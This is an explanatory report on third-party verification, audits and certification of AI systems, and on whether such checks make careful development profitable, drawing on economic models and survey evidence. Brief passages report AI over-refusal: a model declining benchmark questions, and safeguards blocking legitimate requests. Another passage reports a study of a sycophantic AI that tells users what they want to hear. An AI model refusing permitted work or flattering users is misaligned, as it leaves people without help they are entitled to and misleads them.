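# Third-party verification of AI systems and whether it can make responsible development pay

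## What third-party verification of AI systems involves

In third-party verification of AI systems, an independent body checks an AI system, or the company that makes it, on behalf of people who cannot easily do so themselves. The body may test a language model, read a developer's internal records or examine how a company manages risk. Other industries have long had such checks, with outside auditors for company accounts and testing laboratories for consumer goods. AI lags behind them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models.

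Third-party verification exists because buyers lack information about AI systems. A hospital that wants to buy a tool for summarising referral letters can watch a demonstration and read the seller's brochure, but it cannot see how the seller built the tool or how often it failed during development. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, divides the problem into two parts. Someone has to find out whether the system deserves trust, and then someone has to pass the evidence on in a form the hospital can use. When either task is not done, buyers trust systems that do not deserve it or reject good ones.

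### The vocabulary

People in the field do not agree on its terms. In August 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking for comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" should mean, in a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The most settled definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for testing and certification generally rather than for AI specifically.

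Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. Suppose the seller of the letter-summarising tool claims that it picked out 98% of the drug names in a set of 5,000 letters. A verifier can rerun the test to check the figure. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Even if the 98% is correct, that figure may be of little use to a hospital whose letters arrive as scanned handwriting. ISO/IEC distinguishes the two partly by time, with verification applying to results already obtained and validation to an intended future use. NIST points out in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that nobody can validate a system without knowing the user, the setting and what the organisation requires, whereas a verifier can work from the specification alone.

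"Evaluation" is a broader term. NIST uses it for any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria, so verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strict and repeatable procedure for measuring particular characteristics, and interviewing users would be another. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or company, and they put both under "assessment". The distinction matters because a developer may claim very little. If its only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", to use their example, a verifier has almost nothing to check. They therefore want auditors to evaluate companies against outside standards too, whatever the companies claim.

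An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's systems, records and claims against criteria set in advance. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how people apply it to very different kinds of evaluation, and proposes limiting it to those in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches an outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. A journalist who exposes a flawed algorithm from outside does valuable work, but it isn't an audit under this definition. People can also overestimate what a proper audit covers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors take on. They propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels to show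 how much confidence different audits of a leading developer can give.

Assurance is a broader term still. The British government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which for AI is trustworthiness. Developers and deployers also carry out assurance on their own systems. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and said third-party firms were a relatively small portion of it.

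Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish assurance from audit more sharply. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to help its builders improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. For instance, the audits that Brundage and colleagues have in mind include governance records, staff interviews and continuous monitoring, so they would count as assurance under this definition. It is simplest to treat an audit as one part of assurance, which Kim and colleagues also allow. When a company advertises either one, what the assessors examined and when they examined it matter more than which term the company uses.

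Some of this work ends in certification, a written statement by an independent body that a system, process or organisation meets a stated standard. When a company makes such a statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a "declaration". They add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. The accreditor examines the certifier or laboratory but does not test the AI system, so accreditation is not direct evidence that the system works.

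### First, second and third parties

How much others trust a check depends a good deal on who did it. ISO and IEC classify checks by the checker's relation to the product. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product or a consultant under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

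Under these definitions, a certifier that takes a developer's fee is still a third party as long as the developer does not control it. Some writers on AI auditing are stricter. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which argues for audits by civil society in the European Union, reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer, and counts contractors, including the big accountancy firms, as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors the company hires and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits it does not hire. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) report an older convention, in which a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Kim and colleagues require only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops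 and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include an employee from another department.

A firm that audits a developer for a fee can therefore be a third party, a second party or an "external" auditor, depending on whose terms apply. These usages differ on whether payment should disqualify a checker. ISO/IEC allow for the concern about payment because they distinguish independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (freedom from bias or conflicts of interest), and a body can have one without the other. In the wide sense, a verifier is any body independent of the developer and the buyer that tests, audits or certifies an AI system or its maker, whoever pays. Its impartiality has to be assessed case by case.

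### Who wants to know what

An AI product often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. The seller of the hospital's tool may be a vendor that trained no model itself, but pays a large developer to use a language model and builds its own software around it. According to NIST, the model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to learn how resellers and end users apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The vendor has some of both kinds of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that relies on another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

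| Actor | Place in the chain | What it wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a model or builds a system from it | Which standards apply, and whether meeting them limits its liability |
| Vendor | A developer that builds a product on another company's model | Whether that model behaves as its maker claims, and when it changes |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use, often after buying it | Whether the system suits its own work and complies with the law |
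| Verifier | Tests, audits or certifies the system or its maker | Which criteria to apply, and whether the evidence is reliable and complete |
| Accreditor | Assesses certifiers and laboratories | Whether they are competent, impartial and consistent |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's report: a buyer, insurer, investor or regulator | How much weight the findings will bear for the decision at hand |
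| Person affected | Lives with the results, usually outside every contract | Enough about AI's part in a decision to exercise their rights |

### Four checks

Accountants expect an assurance engagement to have five elements: three parties (one responsible for the matter, one who examines it and one who uses the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. CDEI applied this list to AI, where it helps show what a given check consists of.

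A developer might publish its new model's score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real commissioned projects, each with a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work. One project asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the score is the share of projects in which judges rate the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Although outsiders wrote that criterion, the check is first-party if the developer runs the test to inform customers and investors, and the published score is a claim that a verifier could then check. The scoring rules need attention even when outsiders run the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from June 2026, describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which declined to answer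 some of the questions. The model ranked at or near the top when another Anthropic model answered those questions in its place, but its ranking dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

The hospital could instead run its own trial, in which the tool summarises a month of the hospital's letters and doctors there compare the summaries with the originals. This is validation, and NIST uses a buyer's check of this kind to illustrate the term. The check is second-party because the hospital tests the product against its own needs and for its own use. It comes closer than any other check to the conditions of use, but it is expensive for what it yields, since the next hospital learns nothing unless the first one shares its results. The hospital also learns little from the trial about how well the vendor protects patients' data.

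Governments test some models before release. The best-known tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, examines unreleased models from leading developers for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that it has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill. Goodwill may not be enough if a company's own government objects. According to a newspaper report that The Straits Times carried in October, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and dropped the request only in autumn 2026.

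Such a test is an evaluation because it can look for dangers the developer has made no claims about. The results are useful to the government and to the developer, which can fix what the testers find. Other relying parties may get much less from them. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but by September it had not released the text (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A buyer who heard that a model had gone through those tests could not have looked up the criteria. The institutes also do not fit neatly among the three kinds of party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts regulatory agencies as third parties, while ISO/IEC count consumer regulators as second parties, and the British institute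 is hardly a regulator because it has no power to compel anyone.

For a management-system certificate, the certifier examines the company. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. A certifier compares the company's arrangements with the standard's requirements and issues a certificate that customers and regulators can consult. This is full third-party certification, and the certifiers may themselves be accredited. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been developing a scheme for bodies that certify against this standard. The hospital can learn from such a certificate that its vendor has a recognised system for managing AI, but not whether the tool finds the drug names.

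Checks like these cost money, which a developer that submits to them has to earn back. Brundage and colleagues expect that it can, because buyers who can tell careful developers from careless ones will favour the careful ones. They also concede that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may bear costs that their rivals avoid.

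## The argument that verification makes safety profitable

Most advocates of verification expect buyers to cover its cost. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the AI testing company Resaro, makes the case by comparing AI systems with cars. A car buyer expects a stopping distance and a crash-test rating, and a dealer who refused to provide them would lose the sale. An AI vendor that answers a question about security with "Trust us" loses nothing, because buyers have no independent figures to compare. If they had such figures, developers who invested in quality would earn more and weaker products would come under pressure.

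This argument depends on six premises:

1. Buyers value safety enough to pay for it.
2. Buyers cannot judge safety for themselves.
3. A verifier can measure it.
4. The verifier reports truthfully what it finds.
5. The report reaches buyers and still fits the system they use.
6. What buyers reward is what protects everyone.

The first five premises explain how a careful developer could earn more than a careless one. Buyers will pay extra for verification only if they value safety and can't judge it themselves. Measurement, honesty and delivery can each fail separately. For example, even a sound test, honestly run, is of little use to the hospital with its letter-summarising tool if the vendor switches to a different language model the following week. The sixth premise connects the developer's profit to the public's safety. It is needed because the other five could all hold while people who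 never bought the system remained exposed to its risks.

### How hidden quality drives out careful sellers

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why sellers of good products may leave a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. In his example, the owner of a second-hand car learns over time whether it is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of sound cars, so they keep them. The cars still on offer are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw. Economists call this loss of good products adverse selection.

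The process can destroy a market completely. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

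A simple example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose buyers value a careful system at 100 and a careless one at 60. A careful system costs 80 to supply, a careless one costs 50, and 40% of sellers are careful. Suppose also that buyers compete with one another, so a system sells for whatever they believe it is worth. If buyers could tell the two kinds apart, a careful seller would earn 20 on each sale and a careless one 10.

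Since buyers cannot tell careful systems from careless ones, they offer the average value, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. Careful sellers would lose 4 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only careless systems remain and cut their offer to 60. Careless sellers still earn 10 on each sale, but sales of careful systems, which would have created twice as much value, no longer happen.

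The careful sellers could stay if they made up at least half of the market, because the average value would then reach 80. But at a price of 80, a careful seller breaks even while a careless one earns 30, so any developer free to choose would choose carelessness. Akerlof explained that good quality raises the average for all sellers, so most of the return goes to the group and very little to the seller who paid for it.

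Markets have remedies besides verifiers. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and professional licences, and observes that a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. That works best when customers notice the failure. Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that people often cannot connect a bad outcome with a defect in the product, and that experience helps little with things they seldom buy. If the hospital's tool leaves a drug out of a summary and no doctor rereads the letter, the vendor's reputation does not suffer.

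### Why good sellers might disclose unprompted

About a decade after Akerlof's article, economists found a reason to think that good sellers could solve the problem themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. If the seller stays silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they have heard. A seller who expects this does best to tell the whole truth, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the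 same customers again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The best seller discloses first, which lowers buyers' opinion of those who remain silent. The next best then has a reason to disclose, and so on, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. If AI markets worked this way, careful developers would publish their evidence, buyers would infer that silent developers were careless, and governments would not need to require disclosure.

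Grossman's result applies only to claims that are easy to communicate and check, such as the number of apples in a box. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not easy to check, because nobody has settled what "best" means. A developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's. Grossman shows that a full warranty can replace disclosure when quality is hard to describe but a breakdown is easy to see, as with a car. For AI, this helps only with failures that customers can recognise and trace to the product.

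Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. Developers can do the same when they choose which benchmark scores to announce. A buyer can assume the missing scores are no better than those shown, but cannot work out how bad they are.

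Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and conclude that real markets often break them. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products, but an AI developer may not, because its model may have abilities that nobody has looked for. A duty to disclose can make sellers less likely to find out. A drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them, and a developer that must report every dangerous capability would have a similar reason not to look. If an outside verifier chooses its own tests, the developer no longer decides whether to look.

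Buyers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one participant decided whether to share information with another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An organisation that buys an AI system once every few years gets little such feedback.

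Sellers sometimes withhold information even when disclosure is free and buyers are attentive. Hotz and Xiao show that better information can make customers more sensitive to price, which increases competition and lowers profits for good and bad firms alike. Bad news about a whole industry also discourages disclosure. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. A developer that described a danger common to all language models would be in a similar position, since it might lose more by alarming customers about AI than it gained by looking better than its rivals.

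### When verification pays

An independent verifier can supply evidence that sellers cannot credibly give about themselves. Suppose a verifier enters the example above, charges 5 per unit sold and never makes a mistake. A careful seller can now get 100 for its system and earns 100 − 80 − 5 = 15. A careless seller does not apply for verification, sells at 60 and earns 10. Being careful is now more profitable, but only by 5.

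The margin is thin because the extra 40 that buyers pay has to cover both the added cost of care, which is 30, and the verifier's fee. At a fee of 10, careful and careless sellers both earn 10. At a fee between 10 and 20, a firm that only knows how to be careful would still pay for verification rather than leave the market, but a firm that could choose would be careless because it would earn more.

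A fee per unit also hides differences in size between developers, because much of an audit costs the same however many customers a developer has. An audit that adds 5 to the cost of each unit for a developer selling a million units would add 500 for one selling ten thousand. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2004), shows who drops out when verification has a fixed price. In its example, sellers own paintings that buyers value at one and a half times what the owners do. If appraisal is free, practically every owner gets one. If it costs $5,000, an owner who values a painting at less than $10,000 cannot recover the fee, and buyers will not risk an unappraised painting, so the cheaper ones stay unsold. A small AI vendor with a good product could likewise be unable to recover the cost of an audit, and lose sales without one.

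Errors reduce the reward further. Suppose a careless seller can apply for verification and still sell at 60 if it fails. Applying costs 5 and passing raises its price by 40, so it gains on average if its chance of passing is greater than 5/40, or one in eight. The test therefore has to catch careless systems at least seven times in eight just to discourage their sellers from applying. If it catches fewer and the verifier keeps failures secret, a careless seller that fails has good reason to apply again.

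If some careless systems pass the test, buyers should pay less for a verified system. Suppose that careless systems pass one time in five, careful ones always pass, and everyone applies once. About 77% of the verified systems are then careful, and buyers will pay about 91 for each. A careful seller earns less than 6, while a careless one averages about 11, so carelessness is still more profitable even though the test catches four out of five careless systems. Wrongly failing careful systems also makes care less profitable. Suppose a careful developer has already spent its 80 when the test takes place and must sell at 60 if it fails. Even if buyers trust the certificate completely, the developer loses its advantage over an unverified careless rival if the test wrongly fails it more than one time in eight.

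These thresholds come from invented numbers, and a larger premium or a cheaper test would loosen them. Imperfect evidence can also help buyers a good deal. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found that it did when they showed people an incomplete indicator of quality for each AI system on offer, although it helped less when poor systems were common. Still, the example shows that an informative test can be unprofitable if its accuracy is too low or its cost too high, relative to what buyers will pay.

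### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The example also assumed that the verifier charges a modest fee and tells buyers everything it learns. A certifier that wants to maximise its income may do neither. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a monopoly certifier and found that, under a range of conditions, its best policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard. The certifier can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Buyers think badly of any product without a certificate, so sellers will pay a lot for one, even if it barely distinguishes them from one another.

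In the example, a sole certifier could take nearly all the reward for safety by charging careful developers almost 20, since their alternative is to leave the market. Buyers would then know which developers had been careful, but those developers would earn next to nothing while careless rivals earned 10.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, though it may instead let sellers shop for a lenient one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, argue that a pass/fail label can leave the public better informed than exact scores, because more sellers will take part. A company with a respectable but unremarkable result may accept a pass label but refuse to publish its score. A coarse certificate therefore doesn't always mean that the certifier is exploiting its position. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point to two American labels for home appliances.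 The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met an efficiency standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives exact figures. Developers can decline most AI verification, so demanding detailed scores might give buyers excellent information about very few companies.

Sellers can also respond to a certifier by changing what they make. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose the quality of its product and found that a certifier raises quality, because better-informed buyers will pay for improvements. Quality still ends up lower than it would be if buyers could see everything. For AI, verification could make developers more careful, as its advocates hope, but not as careful as well-informed buyers would want.

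### Harm to people outside the sale

Even fully informed buyers pay only for the safety that matters to them. Harm to people outside the sale is an externality when it does not affect the price. Suppose a careful system in the example now costs 95 to supply and causes 30 less harm to outsiders than a careless one. The other figures stay the same, and the verifier never errs.

| | Careful system | Careless system |
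|---|---|---|
| Price, equal to its value to the buyer | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of supply | 95 | 50 |
| Verification | 5 | 0 |
| Seller's profit | 0 | 10 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 30 |
| Net value to everyone | 0 | −20 |

Replacing a careless system with a careful one leaves people as a whole 20 better off but costs the seller 10. Cheaper verification would not be enough to make the seller switch, because even with a free and perfect test the careful seller would earn only 5. In general, sellers profit from care when the buyers' premium exceeds the extra cost of care plus the cost of verifying it. People as a whole benefit when the premium plus the harm spared to outsiders exceeds those costs. With a premium of 40, a verification fee of 5 and outside harm of 30, sellers will pay up to 35 extra for care, although care would be worth having at up to 65 extra.

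How much this matters depends on the kind of safety. Partnership on AI and Resaro treat safety largely as reliability, meaning that a system performs consistently in the conditions where people use it, and they reject the idea that trustworthiness competes with performance. In their view, a customer-service chatbot that invents information in unusual cases is an unreliable chatbot. For failures like this, the buyer and the public want nearly the same thing. A hospital whose tool omits a drug name may harm its patients and be held responsible, so it has good reason to pay for a more reliable one.

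A buyer can reasonably want an excellent reliability certificate and be indifferent to one about catastrophic misuse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both kinds of risk, and they separate deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks carried out with an AI system, from unintended behaviour, such as errors. Suppose the developer of the hospital's underlying model spends heavily to stop criminals from using it to attack power stations. The hospital would get almost all the benefit even if another buyer paid for this work. Its summaries are no better, and it may find the product worse if the safeguards block legitimate requests about, say, toxic substances.

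The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a smaller example of the same problem. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, while the customer who paid for the system gets what they wanted. Telling that customer more about the system's weaknesses might even make it more attractive to them.

Some buyers value protections for other people, because they care about strangers or fear for their own reputation, and a bank that uses a model wants it protected from hackers who might reach the bank's data. A developer might also build a single safety process that improves reliability and prevents misuse, so that buyers who want only reliability end up paying for both. But where reliability and misuse prevention need separate work, a successful market for verified reliability could lead a developer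 to spend less on protections that no customer sees. Dranove and Jin describe a similar effect in other markets, where sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and cut back on others.

### Closing the gap

Liability is the most direct reply to the externality objection. If careless sellers in the last example had to pay for the 30 of harm they caused, they would lose 20 on each sale instead of making a profit. Even partial payment could be enough, since any expected payment above 10 would make the careful system the better choice, provided that verification still let its seller charge 100. In a catastrophe, however, the harm may exceed everything the developer owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, arguing that competing developers are putting off dealing with these risks and that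 insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

Wide participation could also close the gap. If every seller had to meet the same standard, none could earn 10 by offering a careless system, and a careful seller that only broke even would at least not fall behind its competitors. But a voluntary agreement is fragile, because each company gains by leaving it while the others stay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and there is little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

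The disadvantage may grow over time if companies use their profits to develop new models. A careful developer that earns less can afford less computing power and fewer researchers, and might lose its place at the frontier to a company that takes fewer precautions. If only careful companies accept verification, it could therefore make the leading models more dangerous on average. This effect has not been established, and it depends on how much time and money verification takes compared with the extra revenue it brings from buyers.

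Developers might hold back out of self-interest, since a large enough disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when this risk is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race all the time, and the leader can do better by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that killed many people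 but left them in business would not restrain them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike. Fear of disaster does not restrain companies in this model. Under some conditions they deploy as fast as they can even though they expect this to leave them worse off, and a worse catastrophe broadens those conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, both companies keep earning while they pause, so both have something to protect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger that a company's speed imposes on others from the company's wish to win. Liability addresses the danger but would do less about the wish to win, because a company might accept a large bill to come first.

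Verification could still help here by giving each company less reason to fear that slowing down means losing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems until release, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. A verifier with access to unreleased models could tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, though neither would earn more from its customers as a result.

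## Whether buyers reward verified systems

The first premise is that buyers value safety enough to pay for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a certificate for developers who train their models only on data from a public trust. According to the paper, the certificate can pay only if buyers can tell certified developers from the rest, some buyers care about the difference, and those who care have enough buying power to cover the cost of complying. Surveys can show whether people care, but price or sales data are needed to show whether they care enough to pay more or switch developers.

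For AI, nearly all the evidence is about what people say they would do or how much organisations spend on verification. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of prices or sales for AI vendors with and without a certificate, or for one vendor before and after certification. Nor does anyone seem to have used procurement records to check whether certified vendors win more contracts.

### What people say they would pay

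In 2026 Usercentrics, which sells software for managing consent to data use, commissioned a survey of 11,000 consumers in seven markets (Laleva, 2026). Bernama's *Usercentrics* (2026) reports that 52% said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data, and that the average premium they would accept was 7%. In Germany, 73% said they would pay more, at a premium of 9%. According to Laleva's *New Research From Usercentrics* (2026), almost half of those surveyed said they had already cancelled, switched or spent less because of concerns about AI and data.

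Respondents can give such answers without spending any money, and the survey's sponsor has a commercial interest in them. Even if the 7% figure is accurate, it is a small premium. In the invented example used earlier, a careless system sold for 60 and the verifier charged 5. A 7% premium on 60 is about 4, which would not cover the verifier's fee, let alone the cost of being careful.

People are less likely to answer carelessly in a choice experiment because each option has a price. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could choose neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers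 contained sponsored content. Zou estimated what each feature was worth to users by comparing its effect on their choices with the effect of price. Users placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, and they valued privacy more when the task was sensitive.

That is a substantial sum for a consumer subscription, but the estimate may be too high because Zou's calculation left out the cases in which people rejected both plans. The participants also had no reason to doubt the descriptions, whereas verification is meant to make a doubtful promise believable. To measure what buyers would pay for that, an experiment would have to offer the same promise with and without independent confirmation.

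Zou also found that the most trusted product need not be the most popular. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, against 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Claude's users were about as likely to be on a paid plan as ChatGPT's (34% and 32%). Familiarity may explain part of the gap between trust and popularity. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but never used it. A certificate might help a company in that position by giving people a reason to trust its product before they try it.

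Trust may also bring in customers without raising the price they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people said what they would pay for AI to take over various tasks. A one-unit rise in trust in AI was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. But among people willing to pay, trust had no significant relation to the amount. The median monthly figure ranged from $8.99 for help at work to $2 for mental health support.

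Extra customers could be enough of a reward for a software company, since it can spread much of its safety costs over all its subscribers. However, the study measured trust in AI generally. It does not show that a certificate would create that trust or that the trust would make people pay.

### Experiments with certification labels

Experiments that put a label on an AI system have had mixed results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased both trust and willingness to use AI, more so when the stakes were high. The labels eased worries about data more than worries about how well the system performed. In the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple label also raised people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. It lowered their trust in systems without one, which is necessary if not having a label is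 to count against a seller.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system, although people who trusted the organisation behind a seal trusted the system more. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property, but they understood these seals least.

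Of the label experiments, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much money people would commit. In it, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and chose how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four advisers: an AI with no stated quality check, an AI certified by TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), an AI with formally verified software, or a certified human.

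| Adviser | Mean investment | Median investment | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated check | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The formally verified AI attracted about 8% more money than the unchecked one. But people's investments varied so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), and the type of check accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation among the AI groups. A small benefit is still possible, because the study was designed to detect an effect several times larger. Participants trusted the checked AIs slightly less, if anything.

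One possible reason is that the description of the certified adviser warned that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. A real certificate for a management system should carry the same warning, though a seller might leave it out. Learning later whether their imaginary investments had gained or lost money affected participants' trust much more than the certification had.

Bad marks may not influence buyers much more than good ones. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, which told users what they wanted to hear. Two labels disclosing the sycophancy reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. A label that only identified the system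 as AI had no detectable effect.

All these participants were individuals, reacting mostly to hypothetical products. An organisation that buys AI may have lawyers, a budget and a duty to justify its choice, so it could value a certificate more than a consumer does. But it may also struggle to judge a certificate. In March 2026 techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, held a workshop that started from the premise that procurement staff often have to evaluate AI without the tools, training or authority to do it well.

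### What the verification industry's size shows

Britain has unusually detailed figures on spending. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK. It estimates their gross value added (roughly, what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it) at £1.01 billion in 2024. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and those account for £0.36 billion. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that DSIT classes as in-house adopters.

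In 2024 the official projection for the UK's AI assurance industry in 2035 was £6.53 billion. By September 2025 it was £18.8 billion, although both projections started from the same £1.01 billion. Frontier Economics, which did the calculations for DSIT, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* that the lower figure assumes growth at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of the barriers in the market remain. The UK government said the industry could reach the higher figure "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".

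Starting from £1.01 billion, the first projection requires growth of about 18.5% a year for eleven years, and the second about 30.5%. The second is higher because it makes a more hopeful assumption about the use of AI in general, so the difference is little evidence that buyers have come to value verification more. DSIT reasons that organisations that use more AI will also need more assurance.

The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* is bolder, estimating that the industry could be worth more than £18 billion by 2030, five years sooner. For comparison, the whole British AI sector added £11.8 billion to the economy in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*.

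Even a large assurance industry would not prove that careful developers earn more, because its revenue is a cost to the developers who pay for verification. In the earlier example, the industry's revenue would include the verifier's fee of 5 whether buyers then paid 100 for the verified system or only 60. The industry would also look bigger if verifiers raised their fees, which would leave careful developers worse off.

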